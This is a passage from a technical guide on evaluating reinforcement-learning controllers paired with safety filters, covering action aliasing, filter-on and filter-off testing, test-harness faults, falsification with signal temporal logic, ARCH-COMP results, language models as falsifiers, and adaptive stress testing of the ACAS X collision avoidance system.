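Policies trained with and without the filter interact with it differently. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight in an area 5% smaller than the figure, so they couldn't track it perfectly without leaving the area. One policy trained without the filter and with no penalty for violations. The other trained with the filter active and a penalty on corrections. When both were tested with the filter, the policy trained without it scored 200 out of a possible 250, and the one trained with it scored 214. The policy trained without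 the filter also chattered more, changing its motor commands about twice as abruptly. On a real drone the gap in score was larger, with 264 out of 375 for the policy trained without the filter and 316 for the one trained with it.

Running the filter with the policy trained without it is a good test of how well the filter works when it has to correct actions constantly. The policy trained with the filter on is probably better for exposing the filter's errors, because during training it could find states where those errors increase its reward.

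The learning algorithm also matters. With Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's filters in place, the SAC policies had no unsafe episodes on the 2D path-following task or either 3D quadrotor task. Policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm, were unsafe in 2.8% of episodes on the path-following task and 6% on each quadrotor task. The SAC training also penalized corrections, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, an engineer who tested only the SAC policies would have missed these failures.

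Finally, each training method needs several runs with different random seeds, and the report should include the worst run because an average can obscure a single unsafe policy. In one variant of the CartPole tracking task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), four of five policies were perfectly safe and the fifth violated a protected constraint in 92% of its episodes, which gave an average of 18%.

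### Treating the filter as part of the environment

The simplest way to train through a filter $\phi$ is to leave the learning algorithm alone and treat the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes an action $a$ in state $x$, the executed action is $\phi(x,a)$, so the transition probabilities and the reward become

$$P_\phi(x' \mid x,a) = P\bigl(x' \mid x,\phi(x,a)\bigr), \qquad r_\phi(x,a) = r\bigl(x,\phi(x,a)\bigr).$$

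Oh and colleagues prove that training with a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. A perfect filter keeps the system in the largest possible permitted region and changes only actions that would take it out of that region. The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the region, that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that a technical measurability condition holds. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the region during training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with the filter is then also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any safe policy, as long as it runs with the same filter.

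With a perfect filter, the best achievable return equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as high because the filter passes every action a safe policy proposes, so a safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. It cannot be higher because the executed actions are always safe, so any policy combined with the filter is equivalent to some safe policy.

Real filters are usually stricter than a perfect one. A margin blocks some safe actions, and if the best safe policy uses those actions, the return drops. The theorem also describes only the result of successful training and doesn't bound how long training takes.

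Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on two tasks with a simulated car, because an exact filter was infeasible with more than 40 observed variables. One filter had a sound backup check, with stopping the car as the backup manoeuvre, and allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other used a neural network to estimate how safe the state was, and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered baselines. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines.

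The theorem applies to a policy and filter as a pair. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. With a new filter, the policy operates in a different environment from the one it trained in.

### Action aliasing

Training through a filter can fail completely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyze a problem they call action aliasing. A filter that picks the closest safe action maps many proposed actions to the same executed action. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal for choosing among them.

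Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the filter currently allows nothing above −0.1. It replaces every proposal above that limit, which is 55% of the range, with −0.1. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return of each proposed action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for all the replaced proposals, so a policy that proposes 0.8 gets no signal to move down, even if the best action is −0.5.

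Markgraf and colleagues found that this did little damage when the filter was part of the environment. On their four tasks, all such runs converged, apparently because an imperfect critic is never quite flat. They had more trouble when they made the filter the last layer of the policy and computed gradients through it. In that design, the gradient towards the safe region vanishes no matter how inaccurate the critic is.

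Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron trained on CartPole with the filter in the environment, and 4 of 10 runs never learned the task. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the other six. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

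A penalty on corrections fixed all four. During training they subtract

$$w\,\left\lVert \frac{u^{\text{proposed}} - u^{\text{executed}}}{\Delta} \right\rVert^2$$

from the reward, where $\Delta$ is half the width of the action range. In the example above, with $w = 0.3$, a proposal of 1 costs 0.36, a proposal of 0.5 costs 0.11 and a proposal of 0 costs 0.003. The critic now slopes towards the actions that the filter leaves alone. With this weight, the stalled runs reached returns of 134 to 137 without any violations, and the healthy runs stayed as they were.

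The penalty has its own problems. With $w = 1$, one of the four runs recovered only partly. Markgraf and colleagues found that large weights hurt performance considerably on a pendulum. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk between obstacles. Dropping the penalty raised its success rate from 61% to 76% on the hardest unfamiliar map but lowered it from 99% to 96% on the easiest. *FAITH* (2026) trains policies through a filter with no safety term in the task reward. A small penalty is a reasonable remedy when training stalls, but there is no good reason to use a large one by default. A large penalty also makes the test less demanding, because it teaches the policy to avoid the actions on which the filter has to intervene.

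A policy that stalled in training and never learned to balance a pole provides little evidence about a competent one. The engineer should set a minimum return in advance and report the policies that miss it separately. The report should not omit them, because one of these stalled policies, trained on CartPole, had violations in 92% of its episodes. It was trained with the correction penalty, but its critic learned from executed actions instead of proposed ones.

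### Freezing policy and filter

Many training methods change the filter along with the policy. *FAITH* alternates between updating the two, holding the filter fixed while the policy learns. A test result applies only to one fixed combination of filter and policy, so Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron froze the running robots' adaptive margin at the end of training and tested its final value.

The freeze should cover everything that affects the executed action: the policy's weights, the filter's model and margin, the planning horizon, the solver settings and any random exploration. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for instance, let their filter consider one future action of the policy during training and two during evaluation, which reduced chattering. That choice is legitimate, but the result applies only to the two-step version of the filter.

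During training a policy usually samples its actions from a distribution, but in deployment it often takes the mean, and this difference in exploration noise is easy to overlook. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron compared PPO policies that used a Gaussian with ones that used a distribution confined to the range the motors can deliver. The mean of a Gaussian can fall outside that range, so the deployed policy may sit permanently at a motor limit. On CartPole balancing, one of the five Gaussian policies violated a constraint in every episode, while none of the five with the confined distribution did.

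### What to record

For each step, the log should record the state, the proposed and executed actions, the predicted and actual value of $h$ for every constraint, the slack, whether the filter fell back on a backup controller, and how long the filter took. The states alone determine whether an episode passes or fails, and the other entries help explain the result.

**Interventions.** The share of steps on which the filter changes the action shows how much the policy relies on it, but is a poor measure of safety. On Walker, lowering $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raised that share from about 26% to 66%, while violations fell only slightly, from 2.4% to 2.0% of steps. On the 3D hovering task, one alternative barrier intervened on over 99% of steps and still left 6.4% of PPO episodes unsafe, while the simplest barrier intervened on 1% to 2% of steps and left 2.4% unsafe.

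**Slack** is how far the filter relaxed its constraints on a step, and the filter's optimization includes a penalty for it. If the penalty is linear and its weight is large enough, the filter uses slack only when no action satisfies all the constraints, as Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron prove for their quadratic program. Any slack in the log then means that no fully compliant action existed. With a purely quadratic penalty, small relaxations add almost nothing to the objective, so the filter may use slack even when a fully compliant action exists.

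Frequent use of slack can show that a filter is wrong for the task. In one navigation task, a robot circles inside a square, and the filter used slack on 0.3% of steps and no episodes were unsafe. In another, the robot runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push away from a wall. A filter that looks one step ahead cannot plan that turn. With SAC policies, it used slack on 10.6% of steps and about 26% of episodes were unsafe, more than for policies trained with a penalty for violations and no filter. Increasing the margin did not help because the actuators were already at their limit.

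If the filter has a backup controller, the test should record how often the backup takes over and why. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* makes a fixed number of attempts to improve the proposed action and switches to the backup if none of them yields a safe one. A fallback can therefore mean that no safe action existed or that the search stopped too early, and more computing time fixes only the second problem.

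### Near-active steps

Coverage on all steps is a poor summary, because a residual outside the margin often does no harm. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's Proposition 2 identifies the steps on which it does. Define the surplus as the room that the executed action leaves beyond what the tightened barrier condition demands:

$$s_t = h(\hat{x}_{t+1}) - (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) - \rho.$$

The surplus is zero when the filter has pushed the action right up to the constraint, and negative when it used slack. The residual is $e_t = h(x_{t+1}) - h(\hat{x}_{t+1})$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

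$$h(x_{t+1}) = (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) + \rho + s_t + e_t.$$

The original barrier condition, $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$, therefore holds exactly when

$$e_t \ge -(\rho + s_t).$$

The protection on a step is therefore the margin plus the surplus. With a margin of 0.1 m and a surplus of 0.9 m, a residual of −0.5 m is harmless. With the same margin and no surplus, a residual of −0.11 m breaks the condition. If the filter used 0.1 m of slack, that cancels the margin, and any error in the dangerous direction breaks the condition.

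Coverage on near-active steps, those with $s_t < \rho$, should have its own score. Only residuals in the dangerous direction should count as misses, since ending up further inside the safe set than predicted does not reduce safety.

The proposition also implies that the probability of the condition failing anywhere in an episode is at most the expected number of steps with $e_t < -(\rho + s_t)$, summed over all constraints. This bound is weak for long episodes. An average of one failing step per thousand gives a bound of 1 for an episode of 1,000 steps. The bound is more useful for diagnosis than for approval, which should be based on counting failed episodes.

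### Running with the filter on and off

When a system with a safety filter stays safe in a test, either the policy or the filter may be responsible. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) points out that the filter can keep correcting an incompetent policy, so the executed actions look fine. In other cases, the policy would have been safe without the filter, so the test has hardly exercised the filter.

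Running each policy with and without the filter, from the same starting states and with the same disturbances, separates the filter's effect from the policy's. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron ran SAC policies both ways, after training them through the filter with a correction penalty. The table combines those results with their measurements on near-active steps. The fourth column is the share of steps on which the barrier condition failed.

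| Task | Near-active steps | Coverage on these | Condition failed | Unsafe episodes, filter on | Unsafe episodes, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 3.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| CartPole, tracking | 18.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, path following | 2.8% | 96% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 0.2% | 92% | 0.07% | 0% | 0.1% |
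| Quadrotor 3D, path following | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Walker | 69% | 97% | 1.9% | 80% | 80% |
| HalfCheetah | 99% | 95% | 4.8% | 28% | 84% |

CartPole provides the best evidence for the filter, because the policies had safety problems only when they ran without it. The quadrotor results look just as good but are much weaker evidence, because at most 3% of steps were near-active and the policies were almost as safe without the filter. A filter with a badly wrong model could also have passed the quadrotor test.

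Coverage should be read together with the share of steps that are near-active, as the two running robots show. On the quadrotor, coverage was 92% to 96% on the near-active steps, and these were so few that at most 0.1% of all steps failed the condition. On the running robots, coverage was 95% to 97%, but 2% to 5% of all steps failed because most were near-active. Failing the condition means that $h$ fell faster than allowed, which is not yet a violation, and it may take several such steps for $h$ to go below zero. The filter still prevented many unsafe episodes on HalfCheetah. On Walker it did not change the number of unsafe episodes, although it may have reduced the violations within each one.

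The table has no example of a fourth outcome, in which the system is safe without the filter and unsafe with it. This happened to the one-dimensional system whose calibrated margin drove it out of the permitted region. A test run only with the filter on would not have shown that the filter caused the failure.

Filter-off runs also show how much a policy has come to rely on the filter. A drone policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a correction penalty of weight 1 scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. One trained with a weight of 10 scored 211 either way. But all of their policies had violations without the filter, however they were trained. In Cinun and Hu's tests on walking robots, switching off the filter cut one method's success rate from 90% to 77% and their own method's from 99.7% to 95%.

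It is debatable whether a policy's reliance on its filter is a defect. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues see no problem with it as long as the filter stays on, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues supports them, since the policy only has to be optimal in combination with the filter. But filters time out, lose sensors and get replaced. An engineer who knows that the policy scores 31 without its filter will plan for those events differently than if it scored 211.

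Logging a policy's proposed actions with the filter on doesn't replace testing it with the filter off. Wang compared two versions of a small heating controller, one of which had trained with a limit on how much the filter could correct it. With a barrier filter and a second safety layer active, the predicted violations of their proposed actions differed by only 0.0055 on average. Without the second layer, the difference was 0.333, about sixty times as large. The safety layers had probably kept both controllers in easy states, where even a poor controller proposes acceptable actions.

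That study also shows why each safety layer needs its own switch and its own log. For one neural network policy, the second layer made 85% of all corrections, so crediting them to the barrier filter would have been badly wrong. When Wang removed the second layer, another policy's energy use rose from about 590 kWh to 2.6 million kWh. That policy had learned to minimize a predicted energy cost, and without the layer it moved to settings where the prediction was meaningless. The buildings were simulated, and filter-off tests of an untrusted policy should be run in simulation.

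### Fresh seeds and a working test harness

The random seed of a test episode determines its starting state and disturbances. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron fixed all their episode seeds before seeing any results and used separate seeds for each disturbance. An engineer who adjusts the margin until 50 episodes pass has fitted the margin to those episodes and needs new ones to test it. The filter-on and filter-off runs should share seeds so that the filter is the only difference between them. A formal certificate needs another set of seeds that nobody has used for anything else.

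A closed-loop test is useful only if the software runs what the engineer configured. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron set a range of starting states for quadrotors in Safe-Control-Gym, a public benchmark, but the benchmark silently replaced that range with its own defaults. About a third of the 2D episodes and two thirds of the 3D episodes therefore began outside the angle limit, so they were unsafe before the filter had done anything. Once a constraint is broken, their filter is designed only to keep $h$ from falling further, not to bring the quadrotor back within the limit.

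The benchmark's second fault was that the figure of eight the 3D quadrotor was supposed to fly exceeded the velocity limit on 41% of its steps. The task therefore rewarded the policy for velocity violations that the test counted against it. The path was shrunk to 0.7 of its original size to make it feasible.

An earlier version of their study reported that the filter reduced violations on quadrotor tracking by 96.8%. After finding the two faults, they withdrew the claim and repeated every experiment. The original figure probably measured mostly how the controllers behaved after a bad start. It gave little indication of whether the filter keeps a safe system safe.

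Both faults were easy to detect once someone checked for them. The engineer can evaluate every constraint on the first state of each episode and plot the starting states against the configured range. Running the reference path through the same constraints, without a policy, would have exposed the velocity problem. The engineer can also include a policy that is certain to fail. If the car from the wall example drives at 20 m/s with its filter off and the harness records no collision, the fault is in the harness.

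## Automatic search for disturbances that cause a failure

Falsification is a deliberate search for disturbances that make the system fail, such as an unusual combination of wind, sensor noise and delay. The engineer fixes the policy, the filter and the starting state. An algorithm then chooses the disturbances, runs the episode in a simulator, and uses the result to choose the next disturbances. These can include the behaviour of other people and machines, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road. (The same algorithms can also search over starting states and proposed actions.)

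*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. An engineer should decide early which of these three tasks a test is for, because a method that finds failures very well may give almost no information about how often they happen.

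### Robustness scores

The algorithm needs a precise requirement and a number for how close each episode came to breaking it. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides both. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form $h(x(t)) \ge 0$, which engineers combine with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "always between times $a$ and $b$", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some point between $a$ and $b$". The robustness score $\rho$ is positive if the episode meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For an inequality, the score is simply the value of $h$. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and the time operators take the minimum or maximum over their window:

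$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t'), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t').$$

The lowest value that a barrier function reaches in an episode is therefore the robustness of the requirement "always $h \ge 0$".

For the car that drives towards a wall, the requirement could be $\mathbf{G}_{[0,15]}(d \ge 0)$, meaning that the distance $d$ to the wall, in metres, must not fall below zero during the first 15 seconds. The score is the smallest value of $d$ during the episode. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to brake 36.3 m from the wall, but the car needs 40 m to stop. If the simulator lets the car pass through the wall, it stops 3.7 m past the wall and the score is −3.7 m. At 12 m/s, the score is +0.6 m.

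Now let the search vary two things: the deceleration $a$ that the brakes deliver on a given road, and a delay $\tau$ before they respond. At 20 m/s the score is

$$\rho(a,\tau) = 36.33 - 20\,\tau - \frac{200}{a}.$$

With braking at the 6 m/s² that the filter assumes and no delay, the score is 3.0 m. Adding only a 0.1 s delay lowers it to 1.0 m, and reducing only the braking to 5.75 m/s² lowers it to 1.55 m. Together, the two changes give −0.45 m, a crash. A pass/fail result would have been "pass" for the first three episodes, so it could not have guided the search. The score falls with each change, which is a reason to try them together.

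Scores can also mislead a search. If a requirement mentions both engine speed in thousands of revolutions and car speed in tens of metres per second, the engine term can dominate the score. Dividing each signal by its range helps, but Corso and colleagues note that the engineer may not know the range in advance. For requirements about discrete quantities, such as "the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds", the score jumps between a few fixed levels, so most small changes to the input don't affect it.

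### How the search methods differ

Most methods first reduce the disturbance to a short list of numbers. For example, seven values at evenly spaced times, with interpolation between them, can describe a gust of wind. The methods differ in how they choose the next list to try, or the next step of an episode, and in what they need from the simulator.

| Method | How it chooses the next disturbance | What it needs | Where it struggles |
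|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws from a fixed distribution | A simulator | Rare failures |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and mutates the lowest-scoring disturbances so far | A score per episode | No guarantee of convergence, often many simulations |
| Cross-entropy search | Refits its sampling distribution to the lowest-scoring episodes | A score and a suitable family of distributions | Can settle on one kind of failure and miss the others |
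| Bayesian optimization | Fits a statistical model of the score and picks promising points | A score and few dimensions | Long lists of numbers, many samples |
| Tree search | Branches off from partly completed episodes | A way to return to an earlier state | Long episodes, uncontrolled randomness |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an adversary that picks each disturbance from the current state | Many episodes, usually the simulator's state | Inefficient and sometimes brittle training |

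The main trade-off is between how many simulations a method needs and how much access it needs to the simulator. Evolutionary, cross-entropy and Bayesian search treat the sequence of disturbances in a whole episode as one point, so they work with any simulator that returns a score. But the space of disturbances grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and these methods can't reuse the promising first half of an episode that ended without a failure. Tree search and reinforcement learning can reuse it if the simulator gives them enough control.

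If each simulation takes hours, even a few hundred may be too many. One solution is to search a faster approximation of the simulator. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network or a decision tree on simulated episodes and look for failures in that model. They then run each candidate failure on the original simulator. This check is essential because the trained model has errors of its own, and a search will tend to find them. In the neural network version, a candidate that proves harmless becomes a new constraint, so that the search doesn't return it again.

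### Tools and the ARCH-COMP competition

Engineers can use two established toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), to compute robustness scores and search for low ones. Several newer tools build on them. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python successor of S-TaLiRo, lets users plug in their own search algorithm.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares such tools on shared models and requirements. In the 2026 edition, each of eight tools had 10 runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). The main results are the number of runs that found a failure and the average number of simulations those runs took. Because the average excludes unsuccessful runs, a tool that finds a failure in only one of its ten runs can still have a low average. The organizers also rerun the submitted failures where their checking software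 supports the model. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* describes several problems they found when they introduced these checks.

The 2026 edition has no declared winner, and its rankings are hard to transfer to a new system. Some tools need tuning for each experiment. ATheNA's tuning, for instance, involved reverse-engineering every model and writing a hint for each requirement, such as "maximize the lowest throttle value".

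The shape of the input can matter more than the search algorithm. One requirement in the competition was that a simulated car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When participants could choose how to describe the throttle and brake signals, random sampling found a violation in only 1 of 10 runs, after 923 simulations. With the fixed format, in which the signals jump between constant values, it found one in all 10 runs, after about 20 simulations on average. Similarly, a search limited to smooth gusts of wind may never find a failure that requires a sudden gust.

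The ARCH-COMP benchmark model closest to a safety filter is a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. The altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds. The search varies only the starting attitude, with no disturbances during the flight. It covers three ranges: a roll between 36° and 51°, a nose-down pitch between 63° and 72°, and a yaw within a 45° range.

In 2026, four entries found a crash in all 10 runs, taking 46 to 389 simulations on average. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year earlier, a tool called FReaK needed only one simulation in every run. FReaK fits a linear model to simulated episodes and computes which input would score lowest in that model.

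The benchmark is therefore no longer hard, but the spread of results is suspicious. Of the two search algorithms entered for Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X found no crash in any of its 10 runs, while the other, a form of Bayesian optimization, found one in every run, after 123 simulations on average. The competition's checking software does not yet support the F-16 model, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

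### Language models as falsifiers

A numerical optimizer has to discover by trial and error that pressing the accelerator makes a car faster. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, September 2026) gives a language model the requirement in STL, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the results of the last ten simulations. They include the score, samples of the output signals, and the time when the score reached its minimum. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the score is negative.

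One study tested 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and allowed it 100 simulations per run instead of 1,500. It matched or beat the best tool of the 2025 competition on 14 requirements. On six, including the F-16, it found a failure with its first simulation in all 10 runs.

Under one of the six, the simulated car must not go faster than 120 in its first 20 seconds. Full throttle with no braking barely breaks this limit, reaching a top speed of 120.2. Random sampling almost never holds the throttle open and the brake off for that long, and it found no failure in 10 runs of 1,500 simulations. GLLMPro, an entry in the 2026 competition that uses GPT-5 in a similar way, also broke this limit with its first simulation in every run.

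Much of the advantage comes from the descriptive names. When an even smaller model, gpt-5-nano, was given a prompt that listed the inputs only by number, the search needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. Adding the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" reduced the average to 1.4 simulations, with no failed runs. The benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may also have seen them in training. The names could help a model recall the benchmarks as well as reason about them, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

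Language probably matters less in the F-16 result, since gpt-5-nano found a crash in all 10 runs even with the numbered inputs, after 3.3 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as failing on this benchmark, but *ARCH-COMP 2025* states that nobody ran it there, so we don't know how much any more sophisticated method improves on random sampling.

The language model did badly where the names were uninformative or the score had plateaus. It never found a violation of four of the requirements, including two about gears. On another, for a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, it succeeded in 1 of 10 runs, while random sampling succeeded in all 10 after 39 simulations on average. Each proposal also took more than a minute on the car model. For testing a safety filter, a language model looks most useful when simulations are slow and the disturbances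 have an obvious meaning, such as "the car in front brakes". A few hundred values of sensor noise give it less information to use. Stronger models generally needed fewer simulations in the study, so current ones would probably do better than gpt-5-mini.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score tends to return extreme disturbances. Another car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no filter can prevent that crash. Finding such a failure does little to improve the filter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure instead.

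Their method needs a probability model of the disturbances, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which gives the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ when the simulator is in state $s_t$. The aim is to find the disturbances that maximize the product of these likelihoods over the episode, on condition that the episode ends in a failure. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning, or a tree search, chooses the disturbances and receives the reward

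$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, for example the closest distance between two aircraft during the episode.

**Why this finds the most likely failure.** The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so an episode that ends in a failure earns

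$$R_E + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The bonus is the same for every failure. Among failures, the highest total therefore belongs to the most likely one, and a violent crash earns no more than a slight one. The bonus also has to be large enough for failures to beat harmless episodes. A harmless episode with likelihood $P_n$ earns $-d + \log P_n$, so a failure with likelihood $P_f$ earns more only if

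$$R_E + d > \log \frac{P_n}{P_f}.$$

If the harmless episode is a million times as likely, $R_E + d$ has to exceed about 13.8. The miss distance guides the search before the search has found any failure, but does not affect which failure is best. It helps because a near miss loses less reward than an episode that stays far from failure.

In the wall example, the two kinds of search can find very different crashes. Suppose the deceleration is normally distributed around 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s², and the delay follows the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 s. The most likely crash combines a deceleration of about 5.65 m/s² with a delay of just under 0.05 s, neither of which is unusual. A search for the lowest score, with decelerations down to 5 m/s² and delays up to 0.2 s, would return 5 m/s² and 0.2 s. That crash is more severe, with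 a score of −7.7 m, but about two million times less likely.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on a failure that is only locally the most likely. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the search controls both the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. If the probability model makes sudden turns by pedestrians too rare, the search will steer away from crashes that involve them. Koren and colleagues also note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on that of every other failure. This limit applies to each sequence of disturbances separately, so many unlikely sequences can still add up to a considerable risk.

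**Control by random seeds.** Tree search has to return to earlier states, but many simulators don't let users read or set their state. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with an aircraft collision avoidance system that they received as compiled software, so they let the search choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The seed determines the disturbance, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same episode. To return to an earlier state, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to output the likelihood of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

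Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so adjusting a seed slightly is pointless. The search has to try seeds and remember which were good. At each step it either tries a new seed or chooses the known seed $x$ with the largest

$$Q(x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N(x)}},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the average total reward after that seed, $N$ counts the visits to this point in the episode, and $N(x)$ counts how often the search chose the seed there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. It adds new seeds more slowly as visits accumulate. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. Once an episode leaves the known part of the tree, random seeds complete it. A failure that the search finds is just a list of seeds, which anyone with the simulator can replay.

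The differential version of the search looks for episodes in which a new system fails and an old one does not. It runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and gives both the same seeds. The disturbances are the same as long as the two systems behave alike, but may differ once the systems diverge. Each step adds the log-likelihoods from both copies to the reward. The final reward is the new system's terminal reward minus the old system's, which pushes the new system towards a failure and the old one away from it. An engineer who has changed a safety filter could use this search to look for failures that the previous version avoided.

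### Stress tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. In September 2018 a standards body accepted it as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. Both resemble a safety filter because they intervene only when there is a risk of collision, but the pilot still has to carry out the instruction.

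The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. All simulated aircraft carried the system under test and had noise-free sensors. Pilots followed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled their turns and airspeed at all times, and the rest of their flying only when they had no instruction. In the two-aircraft tests, the starting positions came from a statistical model of real air traffic.

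Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated episodes from each of 100 starting situations involving two aircraft. The search found a near collision in 18 of these situations. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the one above. Others required a pilot to manoeuvre hard against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots rarely do. Most of the failures had several causes, such as a turn that shortened the time available combined with a badly timed climb.

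In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 tests, using 1,000 episodes for each test. Some of these near collisions exposed a design problem. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then told all three to fly at the same vertical speed, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. Simulations of a safety filter should therefore include several filtered machines if they will meet in use.

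Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary random sampling on the two-aircraft problem for the same computing time as the tree search, and the sampling found no near collisions.

The differential search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best episodes from each. Of these 27,000 episodes, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from 10 starting situations. In some cases ACAS X had given its instructions later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend very fast. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 near collisions with TCAS but not with ACAS X, from 22 starting situations. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall. The counts alone would be weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, since several episodes often share a starting situation.

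### Why finding nothing proves little

The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one.

One ARCH-COMP model is a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five of 35 seconds. In 2025, FReaK found a violation of this requirement in all 10 runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year, so the 2026 results alone could wrongly suggest that the controller is safe.

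Most search algorithms make random choices, so whether they find a failure also depends on luck. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses requirements chosen so that a standard Ψ-TaLiRo search breaks them in 55% to 90% of runs. A single run therefore misses an existing failure 10% to 45% of the time. Ten runs would almost always find it, but repeating the search does not help if no signal the search can produce causes the failure.

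Testing every possible disturbance is rarely feasible. In the speed-limit example, ten numbers describe the throttle and brake signals. Trying just three values for each takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ simulations, about 40 times the ARCH-COMP budget for one run. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly a set of tests fills the space of disturbances, but a set that scores well can still miss a small region of failures between the tests.

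Part-X is meant to solve this by calculating an upper bound on the share of the search space that contains failures. It fits a statistical model to the scores and extrapolates from that model. For the F-16, the bound was zero at 95% confidence, although other searches found crashes in every run. The bound was also zero for one of the gear requirements in the fixed input format, even though Part-X itself had broken that requirement in all 10 runs. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to break it, which suggests that roughly one input in 74 fails. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds without analysing them. Such a bound should be checked on a system with known failures before anyone uses it to approve a filter.

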